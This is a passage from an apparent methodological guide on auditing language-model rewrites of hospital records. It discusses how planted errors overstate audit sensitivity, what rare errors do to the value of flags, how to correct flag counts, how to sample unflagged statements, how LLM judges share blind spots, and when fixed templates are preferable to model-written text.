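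An audit's average catch rate across error types can differ greatly from the share of errors it catches. Suppose an audit catches 95% of the errors in each of four types but only 40% in a fifth, nulls written as "no", for an average of 84%. If null errors make up 59% of the writing model's errors, as they did of GPT-4's marked passages in the restaurant overviews, the audit will catch only about 63% of all errors.

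Planting 100 errors of each type is a reasonable start. If the audit catches 80 of the 100 errors of one type, its true sensitivity (recall) for that type is probably between 71% and 87%. Twenty are too few, because an audit that catches all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors.

### Why real errors may be harder to catch

Planted errors are usually arbitrary, so they can be easier to spot than the plausible errors a model makes. A random change might turn a 2.5 cm tumour into a 95 cm one, which stands out even without the record. A model that gets the size wrong is more likely to write 3.5 cm. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, that artificial errors can reflect how they were made, so good results on them may not carry over to natural errors.

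Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and planted similar errors in other articles by swapping names, numbers, dates and units. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 52.0% for finding the wrong words in the planted set, but only 16.9% on 147 real errors. People had made these real errors, and GPT-5.4 had no source to check against, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would audit text written from records. Still, the gap suggests that a test on planted errors can overstate how well an audit finds real ones, even when the planted errors are modelled on real ones.

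*FACTWASH* (2026) is closer to record rewriting. It tests whether judges notice when a model turns hearsay into fact while rewriting information for later use. A model judge did well on examples written to be difficult, but it missed 14 of the 20 real rewrites that a person had flagged. Its explanations show that it passed these rewrites because the main claim had survived, even though the doubt about the claim was gone. A judge of patient texts could likewise accept "no penicillin allergy" because the allergy field does appear in the text.

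Planted errors are sometimes a good guide to real ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, but it also raised many false alarms.

Sensitivity measured with planted errors is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Real errors that reviewers find in their random samples make better test cases and can replace the planted ones over time. Belikova and Rykov also describe a compromise, in which researchers set up conditions that lead a model to make its own errors. For records, someone could delete the explanation of null from the prompt or have a weaker model write the texts. A person would then mark the errors. The provoked errors would be too frequent in these texts to estimate how common they normally are, but the texts could be used to test whether the audit catches them.

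### What the flags are worth

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 rewritten records with 40 fields each, which makes 200,000 field statements. If 0.5% are wrong, there are 1,000 errors. An audit with 80% sensitivity catches 800 of them and misses 200. If it also flags 1% of the 199,000 correct statements, that adds 1,990 false alarms. Reviewers then have 2,790 flags to check, and about 29% of them are real errors. At a minute per flag, the review takes more than 46 hours.

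With the same audit, a better writing model makes each flag less informative:

| Statements that are wrong | Flags | Real errors among the flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,900 | 8,000 (81%) | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,790 | 800 (29%) | 200 |
| 0.05% | 2,079 | 80 (4%) | 20 |

The detector in *HalluPeer* shows the same effect with real data. It flagged 22.1% of the correct reviews, or about 250, so about 7% of its flags marked real errors. Reviewers may stop reading carefully if they see that nearly every flag is false. When errors are this rare, reducing false alarms can help more than raising sensitivity. If the hospital's audit flagged 0.1% of correct statements instead of 1%, reviewers would get 999 flags, and 80% of them would mark real errors.

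The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. In the example, the audit flags 1.4% of statements although only 0.5% are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. If $f$ is the share of statements flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the false alarm rate, the true error rate is

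$$e=\frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

With the figures above, $e=(0.01395-0.01)/(0.8-0.01)=0.005$, which is the correct 0.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this estimate becomes unstable when the checker is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

When errors are rare, the correction can be unreliable even if the checker is good. Suppose the hospital estimated the 1% false alarm rate from 1,000 correct statements, 10 of which the audit flagged. The actual false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, for which the formula gives error rates from 1.1% down to zero. Overestimating the audit's sensitivity also distorts the result. If the audit catches 80% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the same number of flags means that 0.8% of statements are wrong.

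### Sampling what the audit passed

A person can estimate the remaining errors more directly by comparing a random sample of unflagged statements with their records. If a share $p$ of unflagged statements is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=300$, this is just under 5%. So if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 statements, the error rate among unflagged statements is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, when a sample of $n$ statements contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$.

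Finding no errors in a sample of 300 statements is weak evidence that few errors remain. In the example, 197,210 statements are unflagged and 200 of them, about 0.1%, are wrong. A sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of those errors. From such a sample, the hospital could conclude only that fewer than about 2,000 errors remain, an upper limit of about 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would need to check 3,000 statements and find no errors. A single error among 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

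The 300 statements should come from 300 different records. Errors tend to cluster in confusing records, so checking every field of eight records would give much less information about the other 4,992. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error.

A sample of field statements can't show how much content the model invented, because an invented drug doesn't come from any field in the record. Reviewers have to read whole texts to estimate that. If they find no invented content in 300 randomly chosen texts, it probably affects fewer than 1% of the hospital's 5,000 texts, but that could still be almost 50.

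### When two checks fail together

It is tempting to multiply error rates. If the writing model gets 0.5% of statements wrong and the checker misses 20% of errors, 0.1% should remain. But the correct formula is

$$P(\text{wrong and missed})=P(\text{wrong})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{wrong}),$$

where the last term is the checker's miss rate for the errors this writer actually makes. A miss rate from planted errors can be far too low.

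Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 errors are nulls written as "no", because the writing model takes null to mean "no". If the checker sees the record and reads null the same way, it will miss all 600. If it also misses 20% of the other 400, or 80, then 680 errors remain instead of 200. In the audit described above, the checker never sees the record, and a program compares its answers with the fields. The checker therefore has no null to misread, so this shared error can occur only if the programmer also takes null to mean "no".

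Adding another model as a checker helps less if both checkers miss the same errors. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, or 40 out of 1,000, if their misses were independent. But if neither checker can detect 150 of those 1,000 errors, and each also misses 50 others at random, about 153 remain.

Overlap like this is common among strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong in about 5% of cases instead of 0.6%. Ten judgements from smaller models together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

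Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but in the study by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Even a different kind of model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for making decisions. Neither study tested judges on records, where the right answer is usually much clearer. Still, where code can do an exact check, pairing a model with that check is better than pairing it with a second model.

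### When a template is the better choice

For a single table with many yes/no fields, fixed template sentences are usually better. Forty fields with up to three sentences each need at most 120 sentences, which one person can check in a few hours. Checking the flags alone in the hospital's audit takes longer than that, and the audit still leaves 200 errors.

A template is also better when even very rare errors are unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one statement in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 statements and find no errors. Few organisations will do this for a drug allergy field, and they don't need to if a program writes the allergy sentence from a template.

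A model is worth using when there are too many different tables to write templates for, when fields contain free text, or when people need long descriptions that read smoothly. Even then, a program can write the sentences about allergies, diagnoses and missing values, and the model can write the rest. The audit should still search the model's text for claims about fields the model was not supposed to cover, since a model that writes about high blood pressure can add lisinopril whether or not a template handles the allergies.
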